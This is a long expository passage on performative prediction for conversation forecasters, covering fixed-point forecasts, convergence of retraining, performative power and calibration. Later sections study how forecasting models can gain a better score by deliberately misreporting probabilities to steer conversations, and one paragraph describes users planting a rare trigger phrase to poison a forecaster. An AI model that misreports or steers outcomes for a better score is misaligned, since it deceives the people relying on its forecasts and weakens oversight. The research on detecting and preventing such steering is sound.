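The imaginary forum that warned people only when its forecast was above 0.50 never settled on a correct forecast, because each retraining turned the warnings off or back on. Long before language models existed, economists and sociologists asked whether a forecast about people can be correct once those people have heard it.

### Morgenstern's doubt and the 1954 answer

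According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so invalidate itself. He thought this was a basic difference between forecasting social events and forecasting natural ones.

A forecast can also make itself come true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to act in a way that makes it true. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

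Medical predictions can help prevent or cause the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. A high-risk prediction can lead to follow-up care that prevents the readmission. But a prediction that a patient will die can contribute to the death if doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment.

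Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can win votes for the leading or the trailing candidate. All three argued that a correct public forecast is possible in principle, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in how people react.

### Why a correct forecast exists

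The reaction function f gives the true probability f(p) of an outcome once people have seen the forecast p. A public forecast is correct if f(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a p a fixed point.

A square graph shows why at least one announced forecast must be correct. The bottom edge shows the announced forecast and the left edge shows the true probability, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of the reaction function runs from the left edge to the right edge. It can't start below the diagonal or end above it, so if it has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

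Suppose the speakers in a tense discussion see the forecast of an attack and calm down, and the true risk becomes

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

These numbers are invented because nobody appears to have measured a reaction function for conversation forecasts. A forecast of 0 leaves the risk at 60%, while a forecast of 1 lowers it to 10%. The line crosses the diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting risk, when p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4.

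A developer who knew f could announce 0.4 immediately. One who didn't could retrain the model after each round, using the attack rate from the previous round as the next forecast.

| Round | Forecast | Attack rate that follows | Distance of forecast from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.4125 | 0.025 |

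The forecasts alternate between too high and too low, but each round halves the error, so they settle at 0.4. At that point the forecast is calibrated even though it prevents a third of the attacks. A forecast can therefore influence a conversation and still be correct.

### No correct forecast, or several

The forum with the 0.50 threshold has no fixed point because its reaction function jumps. The true risk is 0.6 for any forecast up to 0.50 and 0.3 for any forecast above it, so the curve never meets the diagonal. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the modern field, gives a more extreme example. The outcome always happens if the forecast is below 0.5 and never happens otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Such jumps are likely wherever software or a moderator acts only above a fixed threshold.

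A correct forecast can also fail to exist for other reasons. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets in which people are uncertain about the future. He found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

There can also be several correct forecasts. Suppose warnings make people defensive, so that the risk of an attack is 0.2 for forecasts up to 0.3, rises steadily to 0.8 as the forecast rises to 0.7, and then stays there. Forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would all be correct. Retraining would move any forecast that starts below 0.5 to 0.2, and any that starts above 0.5 to 0.8. Two forums with identical users could therefore end up with attack rates of 20% and 80%, each with a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

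A developer who knew this would have to choose between the correct forecasts. Choosing 0.2 because it leads to fewer attacks would be steering, even though the forecast would be accurate.

### From one number to a trained model

A real forecaster gives different conversations different numbers, so Perdomo and colleagues study the whole model. They write θ for the model's parameters and z for a single case, which here means the text of a conversation and its outcome. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises after developers release the model, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case, such as its squared error. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that arise after its release:

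PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the distribution stays the same whichever model developers release. Here θ appears twice, because changing the model changes both its forecasts and the conversations it has to forecast. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- **A stable model** has the lowest loss of any model on the data that follow its own release. Retraining it on those data would give the same model again.
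- **An optimal model** has the lowest performative risk, with each model judged on the data that would follow its own release.

In the worked example, the stable forecast is 0.4. The optimal forecast, 0.425, is slightly inaccurate but makes the outcome a little easier to predict.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that neither stability nor optimality guarantees the other. Developers can check stability more easily, by retraining the model on the data they have and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would need to know how people would react to every alternative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data it helps to produce give developers no reason to change it.

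### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model. Their condition uses three quantities.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the parameters of two models. W₁ is the earth mover's distance between the two data distributions, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. If the only thing that varies is whether an attack happens, W₁ is the difference between the two attack rates.

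The other two quantities describe the loss. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum. A sharply curved loss has a well-defined minimum, which moves only a little when the data change. If

ε < γ/β

then after k rounds of retraining

‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

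where θ₀ is the starting model, θₖ is the model after k rounds and θₛ is the stable model.

In the worked example, the model is a single number p and its loss is (y − p)², where y is 1 if there is an attack and 0 if there isn't. The slope of this loss is 2(p − y), so β and γ are both 2 and the theorem requires the sensitivity ε to be below 1. Raising the forecast by 0.1 lowers the attack rate by 0.05, so ε is 0.5. The theorem guarantees that each round at least halves the error, as it does in the table.

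When the reaction is stronger, retraining can fail even when a correct forecast exists. If f(p) = 1 − p, the correct forecast is 0.5, but retraining moves a model that starts at 0.6 to 0.4, then back to 0.6, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail if either assumption about the loss fails. Without strong convexity, retraining can cycle forever, no matter how weakly the data react.

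*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping data from earlier rounds when retraining leads to a stable model in a broader class of problems. In the example where the forecast cycles between 0.6 and 0.4, the attack rates are 40% and 60%. A model trained equally on both rounds would forecast 0.5, which is correct.

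A real forum also has a limited number of threads. With 400 threads per round, the observed attack rate would typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points, so the forecast would fluctuate around 0.4 instead of settling there. Developers could wait for more threads before each release, but a wrong forecast would stay in use longer.

The 2020 theorem doesn't directly cover language models, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits conversation forecasts because readers see only the predicted number, so two models with different parameters but identical forecasts should affect them in the same way.

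### One conversation and a whole forum

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered a single public forecast, such as an election forecast, but a conversation forecaster makes a separate forecast for each discussion. If Ana sees a warning and softens her reply to Ben, the forecast has changed the outcome of their conversation, but not the comments the model had already read. Researchers call this outcome performativity, and a reaction function describes it well.

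Releasing the model to a whole forum can also change how people write. Some ConvoWizard users learned to avoid words such as "you" because those words seemed to set off the tool. If enough people did this, the words would predict trouble less well, and forecasts could get worse even in threads where nobody saw them. The distribution D(θ) includes this change in the text, but the reaction function f(p) doesn't.

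An average reaction can also hide large differences between conversations. Suppose that people ignore the forecast in half of the threads, so the risk of an attack stays at 0.6. In the other half they take it seriously, and a forecast of p, for p up to 0.6, lowers the risk to 0.6 − p. The average risk is still 0.6 − 0.5p, and a forecast of 0.4 is still correct overall. But the attack rate is then 0.6 in the first half and 0.2 in the second, so the forecast is wrong in both. A model that could tell the two kinds of thread apart should forecast 0.6 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

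The basic theory assumes that the same model always has the same effect, but reactions may change over time. Some ConvoWizard users, for example, began to ignore the tool. If a loss of trust changed the reaction function to 0.6 − 0.2p, the correct forecast would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Researchers have extended the theory to cases where the reaction depends on what happened before.

Developers can try to estimate the reaction function from past conversations. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that trains a second model to predict the outcome from both the text and the forecast people saw. Developers therefore need to record every forecast they show, and they need similar conversations to receive different forecasts. If the forecast depends smoothly on the text and nothing else, developers may not be able to tell whether a calm ending came from the text or the forecast. Adding small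 random changes to the forecasts would let them separate the two.

### Performative power

Morgenstern recognized that a forecast from a monopoly would have a stronger effect than one of several competing forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a modern measure of this strength, called performative power, which is the most that a company could change people's behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm:

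P = maxₐ (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), zₐ(u))]

Here N is the number of people, z(u) describes person u's behaviour now, and zₐ(u) describes what it would be if the company made change a. The function dist measures how different the two are, and the maximum covers all the changes the company could make.

The same formula works for threads. Suppose a forum announces a 0.4 probability of an attack in every tense thread, and the attack rate is 40%. Suppose also that announcing 0 would raise the rate to 60% and announcing 1 would lower it to 10%. The larger change is 30 percentage points, so the forum's performative power over attacks is 0.3. If only a tenth of its tense threads showed forecasts, its power would be 0.03.

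Power therefore depends on both the size of the effect and the number of people it reaches. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with an experiment on web search, in which consistently moving the top result down changed its traffic by as much as 66%. They then imagine a website that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. If the effect is a fifth smaller in second place, Google could influence about 30% of the site's search traffic:

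0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two companies with interchangeable services have none. This power also grows when a company can tailor its predictions to individuals, as a conversation forecaster does. Performative power limits how much a company can gain by steering people, so a company with none can improve its forecasts only by learning more about them.

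Users can have power over the forecaster as well. If a share α of users add a rare signal to their posts and make sure those posts get a particular label, the model will learn to link the two. In a simplified setting, the probability that the signal then produces the chosen prediction is at least

1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

where ξ is how often the signal occurs naturally. If 1% of users took part and the signal normally appeared in one post in 10,000, they would succeed at least 99% of the time. A group of trolls might use this method to teach a forecaster that an unusual phrase means a discussion is safe.

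### Finding a calibrated forecast

The 1954 proofs show that a correct forecast can exist, but not how to find one efficiently. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo shows that developers can efficiently find calibrated forecasts without knowing how people will react, even if those reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. The result assumes that forecasts affect the outcomes but not the text the model reads.

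One suitable algorithm, called K29, makes forecasts one at a time and learns from its errors. For each possible forecast p in a new conversation x, it calculates

S(p) = Σᵢ k((x, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ)) (yᵢ − pᵢ)

where xᵢ, pᵢ and yᵢ are the text, forecast and outcome of an earlier conversation. The function k gives more weight to earlier cases in which both the conversation and the forecast were similar. A positive total means that forecasts like p have tended to be too low. If the total is still positive at p = 1, the algorithm forecasts 1, and if it is negative at p = 0, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it searches for a forecast at which the past errors cancel out.

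This works even if people try to prove the forecasts wrong. After n conversations, developers have n versions of the forecaster, and the finished system picks one at random for each new conversation. The upper bound on its calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many conversations. Developers can also require the forecasts to be right on average within chosen groups, such as threads on different topics.

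Random choice makes this possible on the forum with the 0.50 threshold. Suppose its forecaster announces 0.50 in about two-thirds of threads, which get no warning, and 0.51 in the rest, which do. Attacks follow in 60% of the threads without a warning and 30% of those with one, so the overall rate is about 50%, which matches the average forecast. But both forecasts are wrong when the two groups of threads are checked separately. For jumps like this one, the guarantee covers only tests that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically.

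### Why a calibrated forecast may be undesirable

Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast can have the worst possible score. In his example, the true probability is always close to the forecast:

f(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p > 0.5

No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster that switches randomly between 0.5 and a slightly higher number is almost perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is about 0.25, because the outcome happens about half the time. Always forecasting 0 would make the outcome happen 1% of the time, and always forecasting 1 would make it happen 99% of the time, so either strategy would have a Brier score of 0.01.

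If the outcome were a personal attack, people would prefer the forecast of 0, but it would score no better than a forecast of 1 on calibration or the Brier score. Perdomo notes that developers can instead choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome. Such a loss can lead to false forecasts. In the example where people calm down, a forum that cared only about reducing attacks would announce a risk of 1 in every thread. The attack rate would be 10%, compared with 40% under the correct forecast, but users might soon notice that the warnings were usually wrong and stop reacting to them.

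### Changing people while learning about them

Developers often test a forecaster on a small group before releasing it more widely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how reliable such tests are when both the small group and the wider population react to the predictions. They prove upper limits on the forecaster's error in the wider population.

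If m of the n people in the test group change in response to the predictions, the limit grows with m/n. Testing more people reduces the uncertainty from a small sample, but it reduces the uncertainty caused by their reactions only if the share who react also falls. The limit can also grow with each round of retraining, exponentially if the reactions are strong enough.

The researchers illustrate this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, which may then help those people find work. Within 14 days, 1,816 of the 60,147 people, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded way. The researchers calculated that, with 95% probability, the model's log loss on the wider population would exceed its loss on the whole group by at most 0.30. That is a large margin, since a constant forecast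 of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69. About 0.01 of the margin came from sampling error, and the other 0.29 came from the 3% of people who changed.

They also simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of a second group, assuming that it always led to a job. The limit on the error rose as more people received training, so helping more people made it harder to guarantee that the model would work elsewhere.

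These limits describe the worst case, in which the test group makes the predictions come true and everyone else does the opposite, so actual errors could be much smaller. But a test group can easily differ from the wider population, as the ConvoWizard volunteers may have.

Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the original model, trained before anyone reacted to its predictions, and using later data to estimate how many people react. This gives the strongest guarantee to developers who know little about the reactions, but it may not give the best forecast. In the worked example, the original model would keep predicting a 60% chance of an attack while only 30% of threads ended in one. A developer who had measured the reaction function could announce a 40% chance, and 40% of threads would then end in an attack.

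## When a forecaster gains by steering

A correct public forecast doesn't always have the best expected score. In the worked example, the risk of an attack after a forecast of p is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, so the correct forecast is 0.4, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Announcing 0.425 instead lowers the risk to 0.3875. That forecast is wrong, but its expected score improves to 0.23875.

### Why a small misreport pays

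As before, the expected Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the true risk, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcome is:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

Moving from 0.4 to 0.425 adds 0.0014 to the first part but takes 0.0027 off the second.

Replacing f(p) with 0.6 − 0.5p and simplifying gives

0.6 − 1.7p + 2p²

which is lowest at p = 1.7/4 = 0.425.

A small misreport gives the forecaster a net gain because the penalty grows with the square of the misreport's size, while the benefit grows roughly in proportion to its size. Halving the misreport cuts the penalty to a quarter but keeps about half the benefit.

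The misreport in this example prevents a few attacks, but in riskier threads it would cause some. Suppose the reaction function is 0.9 − 0.5p, so the honest forecast is 0.6. The forecaster scores best by announcing 0.575, which weakens the warning and raises the attack rate to 61.25%.

For any smooth reaction function, if the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

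where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, or how much the risk changes as the forecast changes. In the original example, the right side is −0.5 × −0.075 = 0.0375, which is the gap between 0.425 and 0.3875. An honest forecast has no gap, so it can have the best score only if the slope is zero or the forecast is exactly 0.5.

### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result for any number of outcomes. It covers any smooth scoring rule that is strictly proper, meaning that honesty is the only best strategy when forecasts have no influence. They assume that the forecaster knows how people will react. If the reaction function is smooth and drawn at random, there is zero probability that an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has the best score.

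They also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no outcome and the Brier score, the limit is

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|

where L is the steepest slope of the reaction function. If L is 0.5, the forecast can be wrong by at most 25 percentage points.

The error can come close to this limit when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose warnings make people defensive, so that f(p) = 0.26 + 0.5p. The only correct forecast is 0.52, with an expected score of 0.2496. Announcing that an attack is certain improves the score by less than 0.01, to 0.24, but raises the forum's attack rate by almost half, from 52% to 76%.

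Log loss limits the error because it heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong. In the same example, the forecast with the best log loss is about 69%, and the attack rate is 61%. For a given L, the largest possible error is less than half what it is under the Brier score.

To see how common large errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues used a computer to generate 948 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. We can't infer from this average how people would react to a real forecast, because the reactions were simulated.

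### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

For a yes-or-no outcome, developers can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like, if they know an upper limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with a rule whose penalty for a given misreport grows exponentially as the probability rises.

But such a rule makes accuracy matter much more at some probabilities than at others. If L is 0.5 and developers want to keep the error below 5 percentage points, the rule has to penalize a small misreport about 5 times as heavily when the true risk is two-thirds as when it is one-half. To keep the error below 1 point, it has to penalize the misreport about 4,000 times as heavily. A model trained this way might learn little about conversations with an even chance of an attack. The researchers prove that every rule with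 this kind of guarantee has the same drawback.

When a forecaster gives separate probabilities to three or more outcomes, such as an attack, a reconciliation and one person leaving, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. Under any such rule, there are cases where the forecaster can make the overall result more predictable by misstating the relative probabilities of some outcomes.

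Penalties for dishonesty reduce the incentive to misreport but don't remove it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a yes-or-no forecast with audits that are more likely to catch larger misreports. In one model, the true probability moves part of the way towards whatever the forecaster announces. If it starts at 0.6 and moves a quarter of the way, the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by announcing 0.65. An expected penalty of twice the square of the misreport lowers the best announcement to 0.61. Raising the penalty reduces the exaggeration further but never to zero, because a small enough misreport still improves the expected score by more than the expected penalty.

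Chan notes that a fixed payment combined with audits would make honesty the best strategy. But the auditor would need a rough idea of the correct forecast, and it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm for a dishonest one.

### When several forecasts would come true

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the probability of a run becomes

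f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts would be correct: 10%, 60% and 90%. The table also includes the one with the best score.

| Forecast of a run | Probability after the forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same score, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it. Forecasting that a run is certain scores better than either.

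Requiring honesty would rule out the forecast of 100% but wouldn't settle the choice between the other three. Among correct forecasts, the highest or the lowest always has a better expected score than any in between. In the earlier forum example, the correct forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% have expected scores of 0.16, 0.25 and 0.16, where lower is better. A developer who compared only the scores could therefore end up with the 80% attack rate by chance.

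### Talking down the better reply

A forecaster can also gain by misleading someone who is choosing between replies. Othman and Sandholm published an example in 2010 with two actions and two outcomes. Boeken and colleagues restate it using the Brier score, and the same numbers can be applied to a conversation.

Suppose Ana wants Ben to accept a correction to their page. She can send a detailed argument, which has a 50% chance of working, or a one-line reminder, which has a 25% chance. She asks a model for a conditional forecast for each message and sends the one with the higher forecast.

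| | Forecast for the argument | Forecast for the reminder | Reply Ana sends | Chance that Ben accepts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.50 | 0.25 | Argument | 50% | 0.25 |
| Dishonest forecaster | 0.20 | 0.25 | Reminder | 25% | 0.1875 |

The dishonest forecaster halves Ana's chance of success and gets a better score, because an outcome with a 0.25 chance is easier to predict than one with an even chance. Its forecasts would also look perfectly calibrated, because every reply Ana sent had a forecast of 0.25 and a quarter of those replies worked. The false forecast was about a reply she never sent, so no outcome contradicts it.

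Conditional forecasts do help in cases where no single overall forecast could be correct. If the forecast affects the conversation only through Ana's choice of reply, the chance of success after each reply is the same whatever the forecaster announces, so a correct forecast for each reply always exists. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest forecasts for every way a reader might choose, even about the reply the reader sends. Their proof relies on a reader who picks the less predictable option whenever the forecasts are close to correct. Few people would behave like that, but the result means developers need to know something about how readers choose.

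Even a sensible reader like Ana can't reliably get her preferred option from a single forecaster if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) describes Othman and Sandholm's proof of this and proposes a remedy, which is to score competing forecasters against each other.

The incentive is also much stronger here than in the example with 0.4 and 0.425. A company would need to test each version on about 37,000 threads to have even a 50% chance of detecting the difference between those two scores at the usual 5% significance level. For the two replies, fewer than 50 conversations per version would be enough.

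### Which kinds of training reward steering

All of this describes the forecast with the best expected score. A trained model may not find it, and some training methods give the model no information about how its forecasts change the outcome.

In a fixed archive of conversations, the model's forecasts can't change the recorded outcomes. If nobody in the archive saw a forecast, the model in the worked example learns to predict 0.6, the risk without a warning.

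Ordinary retraining on live conversations leads to the honest forecast of 0.4, at least when reactions are weak enough for it to settle. As Oesterheld and colleagues explain, the training calculation treats each outcome as fixed. It measures whether a different forecast would have matched that outcome better, not whether it would have changed the outcome.

Reinforcement learning on live conversations can measure this. When the model tries different forecasts in different threads, those near 0.425 score slightly better on average than those near 0.4, so training moves its forecasts towards 0.425. The scoring rule is the same, but the reward now includes the forecast's effect on the conversation.

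The incentive to steer comes from scoring forecasts against outcomes the forecaster can still affect, not from reinforcement learning itself. Turtel and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but they scored forecasts of past events, which no answer could change.

| How developers train or choose the model | Forecast favoured in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on an archive in which nobody saw a forecast | 0.6 | Certain, because the outcomes can't change |
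| Ordinary retraining on live outcomes | 0.4 | Proved, under conditions that neural networks may not meet |
| Reinforcement learning on live scores | 0.425 | A mathematical argument, with toy experiments on similar methods |
| Keeping the version with the best live score | The version closest to 0.425 | Follows from the scores, with toy experiments on similar selection |
| A model that searches for its best-scoring forecast | 0.425 | True by definition, but whether models would learn to do this is conjecture |

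Developers might also cause the problem deliberately. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that some algorithms for performative prediction are designed to anticipate how a model will change its data. If such an algorithm simply minimizes the resulting loss, it will look for 0.425 instead of 0.4.

Selection can also happen outside the developer's training program, and Hudson lists economic competition as one possible cause. If forums keep buying the forecaster with the best published score, companies whose models steer conversations could win customers without anyone intending it.

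### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if steering would improve a model's performance but the model doesn't learn to steer. Using programs far simpler than language models, they tested whether changes to the training method could reveal such incentives.

In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is not random at the next step. The program can therefore make a bad prediction now to have an easier task later. Programs given ordinary training almost never did this.

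The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth and makes small random changes to every copy's training settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad prediction. Copies that happened to make their own task easier scored well, so the selection step kept them. A company does something similar when it repeatedly tests versions of a forecaster on live discussions and keeps the best.

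The second test was a game in which cooperating lowered a program's immediate reward by 0.5 points but raised its next reward by 1 point. The researchers set the programs to consider only the immediate reward, so the programs should never have cooperated. Population-based training again led many of them to cooperate.

Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed this test without any selection between copies. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. The program usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it often received the point for having cooperated the time before. It then counted that point toward the value of the current action. Setting a program to ignore the future consequences of its actions may therefore not be enough.

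The third experiment was a simulated news service, in which recommending an article made readers more interested in its topic and affected which readers stayed. The program had to predict what readers would click. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. Among programs with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change readers, the experiment doesn't show how much real readers change.

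Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that each program's influence mostly benefited the next one to arrive. This greatly reduced the problem in the two simple tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

Hudson's experiment is closer to Ana's choice between two replies. A small neural network predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker, which usually chose the action with the best forecast. Hudson deliberately let the training calculation include how the forecasts affected that choice. The network became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose but less accurate about all eight overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving.

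When the network's forecast for an action was poor, the network could improve its score by making the decision maker less likely to choose that action, which left fewer chances to correct the forecast. This shows what can happen when training directly rewards steering, but not how often ordinary training rewards it.

### Would a language model do this?

None of these experiments used a language model, so applying their results to conversation forecasters is partly conjecture. A company that trained a language model on live scores, or used those scores to choose between versions, would create the same incentive. Whether the model would learn to exploit it depends on how strongly people react and how much data the company collects.

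A model trained only on old conversations is less certain to start steering live ones. Hudson suggests that this could happen if the model learned in training to aim for good scores and then detected that its forecasts could now affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a more reassuring possibility, in which the model only adjusts its forecast to match what it expects to happen. It would then settle on an honest forecast without checking whether another would score better.

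Developers could test for steering by giving a model the same transcript twice, telling it once that nobody will see the forecast and once that the speakers will. A change in the forecast wouldn't be enough to show steering, because an honest model that understood people's reactions would forecast 0.6 in private and 0.4 in public in the worked example. A public forecast of 0.425 would be suspicious, but hard to distinguish from an ordinary error. The choice between two replies would make a better test because the gap is larger. The honest forecast for the detailed argument is 0.50, and the dishonest one is 0.20.

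## Using forecasts to choose what to say

Even a completely honest forecaster can be part of a system that steers conversations. If a program drafts several replies and sends the one with the best forecast, it steers the conversation by choosing that reply.

### How much a weak forecaster can gain

Suppose a charity's chatbot is talking to someone who might donate, and it drafts eight versions of its next message. The chance of a donation averages 30% across the drafts, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A forecaster rates the drafts, and its ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true chances. If the ratings and the true chances follow normal distributions and the drafts are independent of each other, sending the top-rated draft instead of a random one has an expected gain of

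gain = r × s × m

where r is the correlation, s is the standard deviation and m is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For eight drafts m is 1.42, so the gain is 0.5 × 5 × 1.42, or about 3.6 points. In 1,000 conversations, the charity would receive about 36 extra donations.

| Number of drafts | Gain with correlation 0.2 | Gain with correlation 0.5 | Gain with perfect forecasts |
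|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 8 | 1.4 points | 3.6 points | 7.1 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 4.7 points | 9.3 points |

Each extra draft helps less than the one before. Choosing among drafts also helps only if they differ in how well they work. If the standard deviation of their effectiveness were 1 point instead of 5, choosing among eight would gain only 0.7 points.

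A poor Brier score doesn't show that a forecaster is too weak to help steer a conversation. Even after correction for calibration, this forecaster's Brier score on these drafts would be 0.2094, compared with 0.2100 for always predicting 30%. That is a skill score of 0.3%, which would make it look almost useless. But even a forecaster that knew the true chance of a donation for every draft would have a skill score of only 1.2%, because a donation with a 35% chance is still very uncertain.

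A good Brier score doesn't show that a forecaster can steer a conversation, either. The forecaster may be good at recognizing generous people but unable to tell which message would work best on any of them. Choosing a reply depends on how well the forecaster ranks drafts at the same point in the same conversation, which the tests on recorded conversations don't measure.

Forecasts for the chosen drafts are also too optimistic on average, because the program tends to pick drafts that the forecaster has overrated. If the ratings in the example vary as much as the true chances do, the top-rated draft has an average forecast of 37.1% but succeeds only 33.6% of the time.

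### What old conversations can't tell a forecaster

The example holds only if the forecasts reflect what each reply would cause. A forecaster trained on old conversations learns which replies came before good endings, but those replies may not have caused those endings.

Suppose half of the discussions on a forum are relaxed and half are tense. Attacks follow in 10% of the relaxed ones and 50% of the tense ones, whatever anyone writes next. People reply politely 80% of the time in relaxed discussions and 20% in tense ones, and bluntly otherwise. Attacks will then follow 18% of polite replies and 42% of blunt ones. A forecaster that couldn't tell the two kinds of discussion apart would give those two numbers, and both would be perfectly calibrated. But a program that used them to choose polite replies would prevent no attacks.

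A language model that reads the whole transcript can often tell whether a discussion is tense, so its error would be smaller, but it still can't see everything the speakers are reacting to. The error can also go the other way. If people apologize mainly when an argument is already escalating, apologies will seem to make arguments worse.

In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020), Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil studied this problem at Crisis Text Line, where volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. They give the example of a counsellor who writes "you're welcome" after a client says thank you. The phrase in a transcript would suggest that the conversation went well, but counsellors wouldn't get better results by writing it more often.

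The data covered the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors. The two outcomes studied were whether the client rated the conversation as helpful and whether it came to a proper close instead of the client going silent. Earlier research had linked good outcomes to several counsellor habits, such as a positive tone. But a counsellor may sound positive because the client is friendly and easy to help.

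The researchers measured each counsellor's habits in even-numbered conversations and the outcomes in odd-numbered ones, so that one friendly client couldn't affect both. They also compared counsellors only with others on the same shift, because the service assigns clients at random within a shift, but clients differ by time of day. About 75% of conversations closed properly between midnight and 6 a.m., compared with 68% in the afternoon.

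After these corrections, the link between positive tone and good outcomes came largely from the circumstances. The strong link between long conversations and proper closings disappeared. It had been partly true by definition, since a conversation that a client abandons ends early. Counsellors who wrote longer messages or echoed the client's wording still tended to get better ratings.

Zhang and colleagues then used the habits to predict which of two counsellors on the same shift would do better. The predictions were right 56.6% of the time for ratings and 50.8% for closings, compared with 50% for guessing. In a simulation, giving all of a shift's conversations to the quarter of counsellors predicted to do best improved ratings in 74% of shifts but didn't significantly improve closings.

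These results help a service decide which counsellors should take more conversations. They don't show that a chatbot would do better by writing longer messages, because counsellors who write more may also be more attentive. Also, clients rated only 29% of the conversations.

Developers can measure the effects of the replies themselves by choosing at random among drafts they would be willing to send. A forecaster trained on the results would learn those effects. This takes a lot of data. For a 50% chance of detecting the charity's gain of 3.6 points, developers would need about 1,300 conversations with selection and 1,300 without. The same data would make the forecaster a better tool for steering conversations.

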